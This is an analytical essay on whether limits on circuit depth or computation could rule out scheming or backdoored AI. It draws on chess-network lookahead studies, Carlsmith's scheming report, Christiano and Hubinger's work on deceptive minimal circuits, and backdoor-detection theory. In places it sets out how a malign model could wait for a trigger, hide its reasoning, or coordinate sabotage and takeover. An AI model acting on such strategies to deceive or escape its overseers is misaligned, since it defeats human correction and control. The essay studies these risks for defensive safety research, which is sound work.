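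The number of tokens between a plan and its result is also a poor guide to the depth the plan requires. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. A model can choose the word in one pass, store it in the cache and refer to it in each later pass, without working through eight dependent steps. By contrast, tracing eight links in a star graph requires a connected search, even though the answer is the next token. The rhyme experiments therefore show that language models can write toward a hidden target, but they provide little evidence of deep lookahead.

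### What this means for a limit on depth

A limit on the number of layers would have to be very low to exclude the lookahead found in these networks. Fifteen layers were enough for Leela to use information about the fifth move of a line, and six were enough for a twenty-step graph search. A 60-layer language model has four times as many layers as Leela. It may never learn to use them this way, but a limit of 60 layers does not prevent it.

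Depth does not explain the low ceilings in the star-graph task either. Xu and colleagues increased the small transformer from 8 layers to 16 and then 32, and it still failed at four steps. A developer who relied on that ceiling would be relying on the training method and the data, both of which can change while the depth stays the same.

The experiments give some support to relying on limited depth and readable reasoning together. On a task with no shortcuts, the language models Xu and colleagues tested could manage only a few steps without writing them down, while a model trained to write out the steps easily managed twenty. A model that needs a longer plan therefore benefits greatly from writing it out, where a monitor might notice it. Xu and colleagues draw the same conclusion, provided that similar limits apply to other kinds of reasoning.

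None of the studies looked for a plan that served a hidden goal, and such a plan would be harder to find. Jenner and colleagues knew the best third move in every puzzle, so they knew which square to examine. They left out the puzzles that Leela got wrong because lookahead would have been hard to detect without knowing which line the network was following. Someone searching for a malign hypothesis would have the same difficulty, since they would not know in advance its goal or when it would act.

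## Plans stored in advance and short lookahead

A depth limit applies to the trained network but not to the training that produced it. Training can run for months and draw on searches far deeper than the network could perform. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. Training searches for a model that scores well on a measure the designers chose, but the resulting model may run a search of its own, whose objective may differ from that measure.

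Training can store the results of planning as habits, which link a situation directly to an action, or as a value function. We can calculate how much lookahead a value function replaces.

### Trading lookahead for accuracy

Take a planner in a Markov decision process with discounted rewards. The planner multiplies a reward t steps away by gᵗ, where g, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Let V* be the true value function, which gives the best total that any policy can expect from each state. The planner's own value function, V, is wrong by at most e in any state. With a lookahead of H, the planner takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected value of

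```
r₀ + g r₁ + ... + g^(H−1) r_(H−1) + g^H V(final state)
```

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards along the way. The planner knows the rules and rewards exactly, so V is its only source of error.

With a lookahead of one, the planner scores each action by its reward plus g times the estimated value of the next state. Each score is off by at most ge. At worst, the planner overrates a poor action by ge and underrates the best action by the same amount, so its choice costs at most 2ge. It could make a mistake of this size at every step, for a discounted total of

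```
2ge (1 + g + g² + ...) = 2ge / (1 − g)
```

This is a standard result, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) uses as a lemma.

Longer lookahead shrinks the error before the planner acts on it. Working back one step from the horizon, the planner replaces each state's estimate with the best available reward plus g times the estimate for the next state. The reward is exact, so the largest error falls from e to at most ge. As Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, H-step lookahead is equivalent to one-step lookahead with a value function that has already gone through H − 1 of these updates. The error is then at most g^(H−1) e, and substituting this for e in the one-step result gives

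```
loss ≤ 2 g^H e / (1 − g)
```

Suppose g is 0.99 and every reward is between 0 and 1, so the discounted total can't exceed 100.

| Lookahead | Bound on loss if e = 1 | Bound on loss if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 198 | 1.98 |
| 10 steps | 181 | 1.81 |
| 100 steps | 73 | 0.73 |
| 459 steps | 1.98 | 0.02 |

(A bound above 100 guarantees nothing, since no policy can lose more than that.)

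A value function 100 times as accurate makes the bound 100 times smaller, while each extra step of lookahead reduces it by 1%. Achieving the same reduction through lookahead therefore takes ln 100 / −ln 0.99, or about 458, extra steps. If the planner had two actions at every step and searched the whole tree, those steps would multiply the number of branches by about 7 × 10¹³⁷. Path doubling could cover them in nine rounds, but only in a predictable world with few enough states to list.

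If the value function is perfect, e is zero and so is the loss, even with a lookahead of one. The planner scores each action once and takes the one with the highest score. The only difficulty is then computing the value function. If NC and P differ, Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that in some environments no shallow circuit of practical size can compute it even approximately. Training can replace search with stored values only where a circuit within those depth and size limits can compute a good value function.

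The figure of 458 also assumes that the planner replans after every step. If it carries out all H steps before replanning, it can go wrong only once every H steps, and the bound falls to 2g^H e / (1 − g^H). *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with this denominator. Making a one-step planner's value function 100 times as accurate lowers this bound as much as adding about 68 steps of lookahead.

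Both calculations favor long lookahead because they assume that the planner predicts consequences perfectly. A planner with a learned model of the world makes errors that build up along the plan. *Look Before Leap* (2025) concludes that longer lookahead helps when the value function's error is larger than the uncertainty in the learned model. In a test on four simulated control tasks in *HaM-World* (2026), the best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were 9% to 86% lower than at the planner's usual setting. However, in a robot-arm experiment in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), longer lookahead made up for errors in a learned value function.

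Short lookahead is weak without stored values. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) considers planners that assign zero value to everything beyond their horizon. If the important rewards lie just past that horizon, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to T/(k + 1), where T is the length of the task and k is the lookahead.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search they could store in a network. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. They then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, to reproduce the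 estimates.

For each legal move, usually about 30 in a position, the program gives the network the position and the move, and the network estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program plays the move with the highest estimate and never examines the opponent's replies. The network could not have relied on memorised positions, because new games quickly reach positions that no one has played before. Only 1.3% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training data.

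The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against programs. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to calling these networks grandmaster-level, because online ratings are well above ratings from face-to-face play and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The only games they found outside online play were five against one person. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the person was rated above 2100 and that a Leela network won all five games.

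Some of the network's failures came from what its training data left out. It received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a repeated position was about to cause a draw. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because the data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%. A mate in three scored no better than a mate in five, so the network could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves when both it and the network rated all of them as winning. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from search.

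Extra depth beyond eight layers contributed little. In a test with smaller networks, Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80%, 81% and 80% of the puzzles. The two-layer network solved 55% and the four-layer network only 41%, so training may have been somewhat unreliable at low depths.

Search still improves a strong network's play. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, one of Leela's networks was rated 2418 when it only compared the values of positions one move ahead, and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. Their own largest transformer reached 2299, well below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that supplied its training data.

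Later networks store more and need less computation per move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. Choosing each move in a single pass, the new network reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the 2024 transformer on the same scale. It used less than a fiftieth of that transformer's computation per move. When it instead evaluated the position after each legal move, it reached 2466.

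Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network, again in a single pass per move, on positions with a forced checkmate:

| Moves to checkmate | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A mate in five lasts nine moves, counting both players' moves. The decline overstates the difficulty of any single decision, because the network had to keep the forced win at every turn, so longer mates gave it more chances to fail. Even so, its stored knowledge was clearly less reliable for longer combinations.

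Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play itself without search. Their main method raised the network's score on mates in four to 81% and increased its overall rating by 12 to 17 points. Training on puzzles alone produced the best puzzle solver in the study, but that network's rating fell by about 258 points. Puzzle scores therefore don't reliably measure how well a network has stored the planning that whole games require.

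### How many tasks need little lookahead

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked how much lookahead common benchmark tasks need when the value function is extremely crude. They mapped every state in 155 tasks from Atari games, Procgen (a collection of generated game levels) and small grid puzzles. In all 155 tasks, each action has a predictable result.

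In 104 of the 155 tasks, a player can play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest average score, assuming random play from then until the end. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found a perfect strategy for 95 tasks, and this rule is also perfect in 80 of those. It is perfect in only 24 of the 60 tasks that PPO failed to solve. Nearly all the tasks needed at most a few steps of exact lookahead before the random play.

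The bound derived above would not predict this. Random play usually scores far below the best possible, so its value function has a very large e as an estimate of V*. But a planner only needs estimates that rank the actions correctly. For example, if every correct move earns a point, a random player earns few points but still earns more on average after a correct first move than after a wrong one.

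To turn this observation into a measure, Laidlaw and colleagues defined a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m random playouts, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average score. For a task with A actions and T steps, it uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience in total, which we can write as T² times A to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest value of that exponent that works:

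```
effective horizon = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)
```

Here m_k is the smallest number of playouts that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding a perfect strategy with k steps of exact lookahead.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The calculation uses a k of 1, and the other 9.2 is the base-3 logarithm of the number of random playouts per action, about 24,500. The player therefore doesn't have to plan ten steps ahead. The playouts run to the end of the episode, so their returns include distant rewards without any planning.

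Delayed rewards don't necessarily increase the effective horizon. If every correct action earns a point but the player receives all the points at the end, the effective horizon is the same as if the points arrived immediately. If only one sequence of 50 actions earns any points, the effective horizon is close to 50, because random play almost never finds that sequence. So a distant goal can need very little lookahead if each good step makes success more likely, but a plan that fails completely after one wrong step is much harder to find.

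The measure predicts real training fairly well. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case bound based on the full length of the task. But researchers often choose benchmarks because learning algorithms can make progress on them, so the sample probably overrepresents easy tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues also limited the tasks to between 10 and 200 steps, and their measure doesn't account for the fact that a network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks that involve chance.

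### Positions unlike the training data

Stored plans are most reliable in situations similar to those in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another 270-million-parameter network on positions from Ruoss and colleagues' data, this time to predict Stockfish's best move directly. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on kinds of boards it had never seen.

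| Type of position | Legal moves | Agreed with Stockfish's first choice | Chose one of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network's knowledge of the rules mostly carried over, but its judgement of which moves were good carried over less well. In some cases, the figures for first choices exaggerate the decline. The shuffled positions come from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the back row, and an opening position usually offers many reasonable moves. That explains why the network picked a top-ten move 89% of the time but rarely picked the best one. The last group had up to fifteen knights and four rooks against a lone king, so many moves may have been winning.

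The network found the whole solution to 55% of puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces and 59% of ordinary puzzles. Stored knowledge can therefore work on some positions unlike those in the training data. In full games of Chess960, however, the network was weaker than programs that search. Those programs could calculate from the rules of movement, which are almost the same as in ordinary chess, while the network relied on patterns learned from ordinary games.

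A novel situation may therefore require a new search, which a depth limit does restrict. The protection this gives depends on how much the dangerous situation differs from anything in training and whether the network can break it into familiar parts.

### Whether training favours heuristics over search

Many arguments about malign hypotheses assume that training will produce a model that searches. A search procedure with a simple goal compactly describes a great deal of good behaviour. The rules of chess and the two equations for game search fit on a page or two, while a list of good moves for every position would be too long to write down. The universal prior therefore strongly favours the search program.

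Some alignment researchers think this reasoning fails for ordinary neural networks. A transformer has a fixed number of parameters, so it gains nothing from a description of its behaviour that is shorter than those parameters can hold. But search uses much of its computation, and a layer that generates and rejects possible moves can't also improve the evaluation of the current position. Someone with only a few seconds to choose a move in Go will play better by using well-learned patterns than by reasoning from the rules. If gradient descent favours the best performance from a fixed amount of computation, it should often produce heuristics (rules of thumb that work in familiar cases) rather than a general search.

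The chess results support part of this argument, since they show that networks can play well without an external search program. They don't show what happens inside the networks, where Jenner and colleagues found evidence of lookahead. Search also has a clear advantage in tasks with few regularities, such as solving random mazes, because no rule of thumb works. When a problem breaks down into smaller problems of the same kind, a network can reuse one procedure instead of learning a separate rule for each.

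A network can also combine stored heuristics with short lookahead. For example, it could use heuristics to pick three promising actions, look two steps ahead along each, and judge the results with a stored value function. The bound suggests that a little search combined with accurate values can be very effective. A language model that relies entirely on heuristics within each pass can still search over many passes by writing out possibilities and comparing them.

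If most of the danger comes from a model finding new strategies for a goal of its own, a tendency to rely on heuristics is reassuring. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model might behave like the chess network on strange boards, following the basic rules but choosing poorly. It would be less likely to invent an effective plan that its training had not prepared it for.

But a system can pursue a goal without comparing plans. A thermostat does this by responding to the difference between the actual temperature and the target, and a capable network could steer toward a harmful outcome through many learned responses of this sort. Training can also find a harmful strategy by trial and error. If deceiving an evaluator repeatedly earns a higher score, gradient descent can strengthen that behaviour until it becomes habitual, even if the network never computes why it succeeds. A depth limit would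 not prevent this, and might make such habits more likely by making search require more computation.

Gradient descent directly favours storing a strategy only if the strategy improves the training score. A betrayal that would help only after training doesn't improve that score, so a network would have to assemble the plan from abilities it learned for other purposes. Christiano's idealised learner, by contrast, also searches over hypotheses that already contain the right plan for a situation that has never occurred, though under a prior based on length, the bits needed to write down the plan lower each hypothesis's probability.

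## How much lookahead a malign hypothesis would need

A hypothesis can store a plan or work it out when the time comes. Storing it makes the hypothesis longer, and working it out takes more computation, so what a limit on length or computation excludes depends on how much the hypothesis stores and how much it computes. A malign hypothesis has to represent the fact that a learner is judging its predictions, predict well in the meantime, recognise when to stop predicting well, and choose the output that does the harm.

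### What each job costs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks the work down in a similar way in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on models that would perform well in training to gain power later. According to Carlsmith, people who worry about such models tend to think that deciding to perform well is easy. In their view, the model only has to notice that its goals are more likely to be achieved if training leaves it unchanged and it gains power afterwards, and that performing well is the way to bring this about.

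This plan needs a lookahead of about three steps: predict well, remain the selected hypothesis, then use the influence. Months may pass between these moves, but a planner that works with coarse states can count each move as a single step. Carlsmith assumes that the reasoning takes at least ten sequential steps of computation, but a hypothesis that stores the conclusion doesn't need them.

In the meantime, a malign hypothesis needs as much depth to predict well as an honest one would, so any depth limit that rules out these predictions also rules out the honest hypothesis.

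The effort needed to recognise the right moment to act varies most. Carlsmith expects this to be harder than deciding to wait, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people, because people may set traps. He compares the model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep staging false opportunities and control much of what the person sees. A model that waits too long gives people time to make their systems safe. If it puts too much effort into checking for opportunities, its performance suffers and training may correct it.

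Choosing the harmful output can take as little as one extra gate, which is enough to reverse a yes-or-no prediction. If the output is a page of advice, the hypothesis has to predict how the reader will respond to different versions, which takes about as much depth as an honest model of that reader. If it does this for 1,000 versions in parallel, choosing among them adds only ten rounds of pairwise comparison. Nobody has measured how much depth any of this takes in a model that was actually scheming.

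### Civilisations, agents and stored conditions

The simulated civilisation in Xu's essay does all four jobs by brute force. Its inhabitants have to evolve, discover that someone is using their world to make predictions, and debate what to do about it. Suppose this took a trillion updates of the simulated world, which is probably far too few. Without a shortcut, a circuit would need a depth of at least a trillion, while the 60-layer transformer from the earlier example has a depth of about 5,000.

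A compact agent has a goal and a rough model of its situation, and it reasons from scratch on every query. It needs about ten steps to decide to predict well, more to check whether it is time to defect, and a short search over outputs. This could fit within a few thousand steps if the agent's model is simple enough.

The remaining possibility is a fixed policy that predicts honestly unless the input meets a certain condition. Suppose the condition is that 1,000 particular bits match a stored pattern. A circuit can check this with one layer of NOT gates, applied where the pattern has a zero, followed by ten layers of AND gates that combine the results in pairs. One more gate reverses the prediction if all the bits match. The check runs alongside the honest calculation, so if that calculation is at least eleven layers deep, the whole circuit is only one layer deeper than an honest one.

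| Limit | Simulated civilisation | Compact agent | Stored condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed termination | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Practical size, depth in the thousands | almost certainly excluded | allowed if its planning is short and abstract | allowed |
| Practical size, depth of about 20 | excluded | probably excluded | allowed |

A preference for short hypotheses has nearly the opposite effect. The policy with a stored condition consists of an honest hypothesis plus some extra bits, so the honest hypothesis always has more weight. If the condition takes 30 bits and the instruction to reverse the prediction takes another 50, the honest hypothesis has about 10²⁴ times the weight. An agent doesn't need most of these extra bits because it works out the right moment from its goal, which can be short. Combining a low depth limit with a preference for short hypotheses would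 therefore disfavor both the stored condition and the agent, although a hypothesis could still store part of its plan and work out the rest.

A policy with a stored condition may have no goal, in which case it would not strictly be malign. It could still do the same damage as a malign one if its condition happened to be met at a critical moment.

A stored condition can also be easy to check but nearly impossible to test for. Carlsmith cites an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A circuit of two-input gates can multiply two 1,024-bit numbers and compare the result with a stored number in fewer than 100 layers. But testers can't show the model the factors, because they don't have them. Carlsmith objects that a model waiting for such an obvious signal may wait too long and, in the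 meantime, help people make takeover harder.

### One false answer or many coordinated ones

All these estimates assume that one output is enough, as it is in Xu's story. A single answer could also do serious harm if, for example, people relied on it to approve a dangerous experiment. Most of the difficulty would then be in recognising the right moment, and the hypothesis would need very little lookahead.

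A takeover or a campaign of sabotage would require many coordinated outputs that adapt to how people respond. A stored plan for this grows quickly with the number of outputs. If people might react in any of ten ways after each output, a plan for six outputs has to cover 111,111 situations, and a plan for twelve has to cover about 111 billion. An agent can avoid storing them all by replanning each time, but then it needs either more lookahead or accurate estimates of how promising each situation is. The earlier bound shows how much accurate estimates can reduce the lookahead needed, but a network would have to learn them without having practised a takeover.

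Sabotage also creates work that waiting does not. Carlsmith compares a spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal with one who also damages the project. The first can behave exactly like a loyal employee. The second has to invent explanations and keep them consistent, and can't check them by remembering what happened, as an honest person could.

Coordination is harder still across separate queries. A language model can read its earlier outputs within one conversation, but it may have no record of them in a new one. Identical copies will follow the same rule, which helps, but they receive different inputs and may reach different conclusions about whether to defect yet.

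*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) classifies the reasoning behind such plans by how easily people could detect it. Visible reasoning appears openly in the model's outputs, obfuscated reasoning appears there in disguise, and hidden reasoning produces no intermediate outputs. A limit on the depth of one pass directly restricts only hidden reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* says powerful scheming probably needs more serial steps than a current model can do in one pass. That seems more plausible for a long campaign than for a single false answer.

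### Whether the smallest circuit would be honest

A limit on computation leaves many hypotheses in the class. In a 2018 post, Christiano considered a much stricter rule that would keep only the smallest circuit solving a problem, such as predicting Christiano's behaviour to some level of accuracy. He asked whether that circuit could be a daemon.

*Open question* gives an intuitive reason to think the smallest circuit that predicts well wouldn't be malign. Suppose a circuit uses a million gates to make predictions and another 500 to decide whether to predict well. On every input that counts towards its score, the decision is yes. Replacing the 500 gates with a fixed yes gives a smaller circuit with the same score, so the original wasn't the smallest. The new circuit can never decide to predict badly. The same reasoning would rule out a stored condition that none of those inputs met.

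Christiano doubted that anyone could easily turn this into a proof. Terms such as "daemon" and "optimisation" were too vague to support a theorem. The 500 gates might also do other useful work, or be so entangled with the rest that no efficient procedure could separate them. In an extreme case, the daemon might be cryptographically obfuscated, with its circuit deliberately scrambled so that nobody can work out how it functions. This possibility rules out any proof that gives an efficient procedure for shrinking a daemon. A commenter pointed out that the proof only needs to show that a smaller circuit exists, not how to find it. Even so, most of the obvious proof strategies no longer work.

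Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude problems that already contain goal-directed reasoning. A commenter agreed and gave the example of a circuit that takes a description of a program and must output each step of running it. If the program simulates a human mind, the smallest such circuit will simulate one too. Predicting a person's behaviour also seems to be a problem of this kind, so such a theorem might not cover the case Christiano started with.

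### Upstream and downstream daemons

The researcher Wei Dai raised an objection based on evolution. Humans evolved to pursue things like tasty food and allies because these led to more surviving children in ancestral environments. A minimal circuit for having descendants might pursue such subgoals directly, because working out every action from the final aim would take more computation. Such a circuit would keep pursuing them in new environments where they no longer helped.

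In reply, Christiano distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that causes good performance in training, as food and allies did for humans. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance helps to bring about, such as its own survival, and works backwards from that goal to the decision to perform well. A malign hypothesis, as used here, is a downstream daemon.

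The argument about removing unnecessary reasoning plausibly applies only to downstream daemons. An upstream daemon does not reason separately about whether to perform well, so there is nothing to remove. Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely but also much easier to deal with, since testing in a wide range of situations should reveal where their goals lead them to perform badly. A downstream daemon would look for the first opportunity to defect unnoticed. An upstream daemon can also come to behave like a downstream one, because if it becomes capable enough, it may realise that it is being tested and start performing well in order to survive.

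### Hubinger's construction

A year later, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive if the best way to do the task involves learning. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a collection of tasks, each a Markov decision process with its own states, actions and rewards, and set a target score B.
2. Consider the smallest circuit whose average score over the collection is at least B. Assume that it works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it receives, then running that policy. The tasks might be to classify a picture after seeing some labelled examples, with different examples each time.
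3. Assume that on one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
4. Combine the collection into one large task, which starts by picking one of the original tasks at random and then follows that task's rules to the end.

If there are n original tasks and Vᵢ is a circuit's score on task i, its expected score on the combined task is

```
V = (V₁ + V₂ + ... + Vₙ) / n
```

This is the same average as in step 2, so a circuit reaches B on the combined task exactly when it averages B on the collection, and the smallest such circuit is the same for both. The combined task sometimes picks the original task from step 3, and the circuit then finds and runs a deceptive policy. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

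The algebra is correct, but it proves only that a collection of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit can always be converted into a single task with one. A commenter on the post pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works equally well for any other property. It doesn't use the assumption about search either. The reasons for worry are all in steps 2 and 3.

In another reply, a critic questioned step 2, arguing that if selecting the smallest circuit removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace the search with a stored copy of the resulting policy. The critic argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, though one written that way would be faster. Hubinger answered that a table of stored answers grows with every new task, while a learning algorithm stays about the same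 size, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm must be smaller. The critic agreed that a plain table would then be larger, but still expected good heuristics to beat a search.

Step 3 requires the inner search to choose a deceptive policy even though selection favours small circuits. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger explains that the fastest way to search for an algorithm is to take whichever is easiest to find, which is likely to be a short, simple one rather than the fastest. The inner search may therefore favour simplicity, the bias that made the universal prior seem dangerous. The missing property, which Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee", is that the outer selection for efficiency carries over to any selection inside the circuit.

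Christiano found the construction a reasonably convincing argument that minimal circuits can be deceptive, but did not want it to discourage research on penalising computation. If someone found a safe and competitive way to search, the circuit's inner search might be able to use it too. Hubinger thought that the kind of learning the construction relies on could arise in many realistic, varied environments, and concluded that penalising running time might be part of a solution to deception but can't be all of it.

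A limit on depth would restrict this kind of inner learning more than a limit on size would. If the circuit improves a policy through 100 successive updates, each depending on the one before, it needs about 100 times the depth of a single update. A shallow circuit would have to use a learning method that runs mostly in parallel. Such methods exist for simple problems like fitting a straight line, but it is unclear whether they could produce a policy capable of deception.

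### Paying for search in bits

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski offered a more optimistic argument about the speed prior, under which doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. If the answer to some problem is 40 bits long, a program that tries every possible answer may need 2⁴⁰ attempts, which reduces its weight as much as 40 extra bits of length. A program that stores the answer needs those 40 bits of length, so searching has no advantage over storing. If intelligence requires either brute-force search or a comparable amount of built-in knowledge, an intelligent daemon can have at most as much weight as a hypothesis that contains the solution and has no goals.

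Demski called the argument "very fake", hoping only that it might inspire real mathematics, and noted that "at most equally likely" is not very reassuring. A commenter gave the counterexample of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1. Trying every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but the school method of eliminating one unknown at a time needs about 330 million operations. Under the speed prior, the penalty for this method is 28 bits plus the length of a short program, whereas the penalty for storing the solution is 1,000 bits. Clever search can therefore have far more weight than a stored answer. Parallel circuits can also solve such equations at low depth, so a depth limit doesn't exclude this kind of search.

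Demski's argument and the limits on circuit size both offer some protection if planning a betrayal is like trying every combination, but neither helps much if there are efficient ways to plan. Demski thought the worst case would be that some kinds of intelligence don't look like search and nobody knows all of them.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the cost of scheming

Carlsmith compared the extra reasoning a trained network has to do if it schemes with the advantage of having a simpler goal. The example is a network with 1,000 layers that can carry out at most about 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the network has to spend ten steps deciding to do well in training before it can start the real task, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available steps. Carlsmith guesses that a simpler goal saves at most a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. On these figures, the fraction of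 steps used is 1,000 times the fraction of parameters saved, and Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage probably matters more.

Carlsmith describes the calculation as very hazy. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its real task, which would remove the delay. It might also store the conclusion. Hubinger observed that if a deceptive model can remember what training rewards, the penalty shrinks to that of the lookup itself. But Carlsmith points out that once a network has stored "do well in training", gradient descent might keep that conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. Ordinary training would then have produced a version of Christiano's smaller circuit.

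A difference of 0.1% matters only if training is sensitive enough to detect it. Carlsmith thinks other factors, such as when a developer stops training, could easily outweigh differences of this size. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* is even more doubtful that the extra time scheming takes would matter. It gives a 75% chance that if someone made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero begin its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, a comparable amount of training with a mild penalty on length would not remove the passage.

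The same author still lowered an overall estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first systems able to make safety research ten times faster. The main reasons were that models learn most of their reasoning from human text, and that R1's written reasoning contained no scheming in ordinary training environments. A commenter objected that an experimental OpenAI model had reasoned at great length about how its graders would score it.

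These extra steps matter less under a hard limit than under a penalty. If an honest hypothesis needs 9,000 steps on the hardest question and the limit is 10,000, a schemer can use ten steps for its own plans without a disadvantage. To exclude those ten steps, a designer would have to know to within 0.1% how much depth honest prediction needs. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), which sets out Colognese's argument about spare capacity on easier questions, adds that designers who measure speed only by serial steps may miss deceptive processes running in parallel.

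Strong pressure for speed can also make models generalise poorly. Hubinger gives the example of predicting how balls bounce in a box. If each ball in the training data hits only its neighbours, the fastest model checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the balls mix. Limiting depth may do less damage than limiting size, because models with very different ratios of width to depth have performed about equally well.

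### Detecting a hidden trigger when it appears

A depth limit can't exclude a stored condition, but it might make one easier to detect. Computer scientists study a related problem called backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as a game about a class of functions that answer yes or no.

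An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses an original function from the class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker chooses a second function from the class that differs from the original on the trigger but on at most a small fraction e of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which, with access to the function's full description.

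If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to d times e. If d is 1,000 and e is one in a million, some strategy wins at least 98.5% of the time, and none can guarantee more than 99.95%. The winning strategy repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's behaviour, then takes a vote among these functions on the input in question. The samples rarely include any altered answers, so the vote usually recovers the original one.

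That strategy can take exponential time, but any class that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if certain cryptographic tools exist. An attacker can then change a circuit's answer on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even if it can read the whole circuit.

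Decision trees are much easier. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, and a random input reaches a particular answer D questions deep with probability 2⁻ᴰ. If two trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that follows the same two paths. If the paths have lengths D₁ and D₂, those inputs make up at least 2^−(D₁+D₂) of all inputs. So if the trees disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the two lengths must add up to at least 40. If the original tree has 1,000 possible answers, 99% of random inputs reach one within 16 questions. The altered tree therefore almost always needs at least 24 questions to answer the trigger, and the defender can detect this by counting questions.

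Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like similar defences for neural networks, but even simple logical formulas cause difficulties. In one of their examples, a formula has a hidden trigger even though every gate regularly receives every possible combination of inputs, so checking individual gates for unusual activity doesn't reveal the trigger.

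*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses what these results imply for models that behave well only during training. Here the training process takes the role of the attacker. The altered answers must be rare, or training would correct them, and this rarity helps the defender. But in the game the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a scheming model would choose its moment through careful reasoning. Training a new model on the old one's behaviour might also reproduce the scheming, because a similar process produced it originally. On the other hand, people can observe all of training, and ARC notes that a defender who knows the secret used to build even the undetectable backdoor can easily find it.

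Circuits of limited depth fall between decision trees and general circuits. In 1997, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that, if certain problems in number theory are hard, TC⁰, which includes a single pass of a transformer, contains pseudorandom functions. Without the secret key, no efficient observer can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones, so no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. The defence based on learning is therefore unavailable for TC⁰ in general. A known algorithm learns functions in the weaker class AC⁰ from uniformly random examples in somewhat more than polynomial time, so a slower version of the defence can work for AC⁰ if the altered answers are rare enough.

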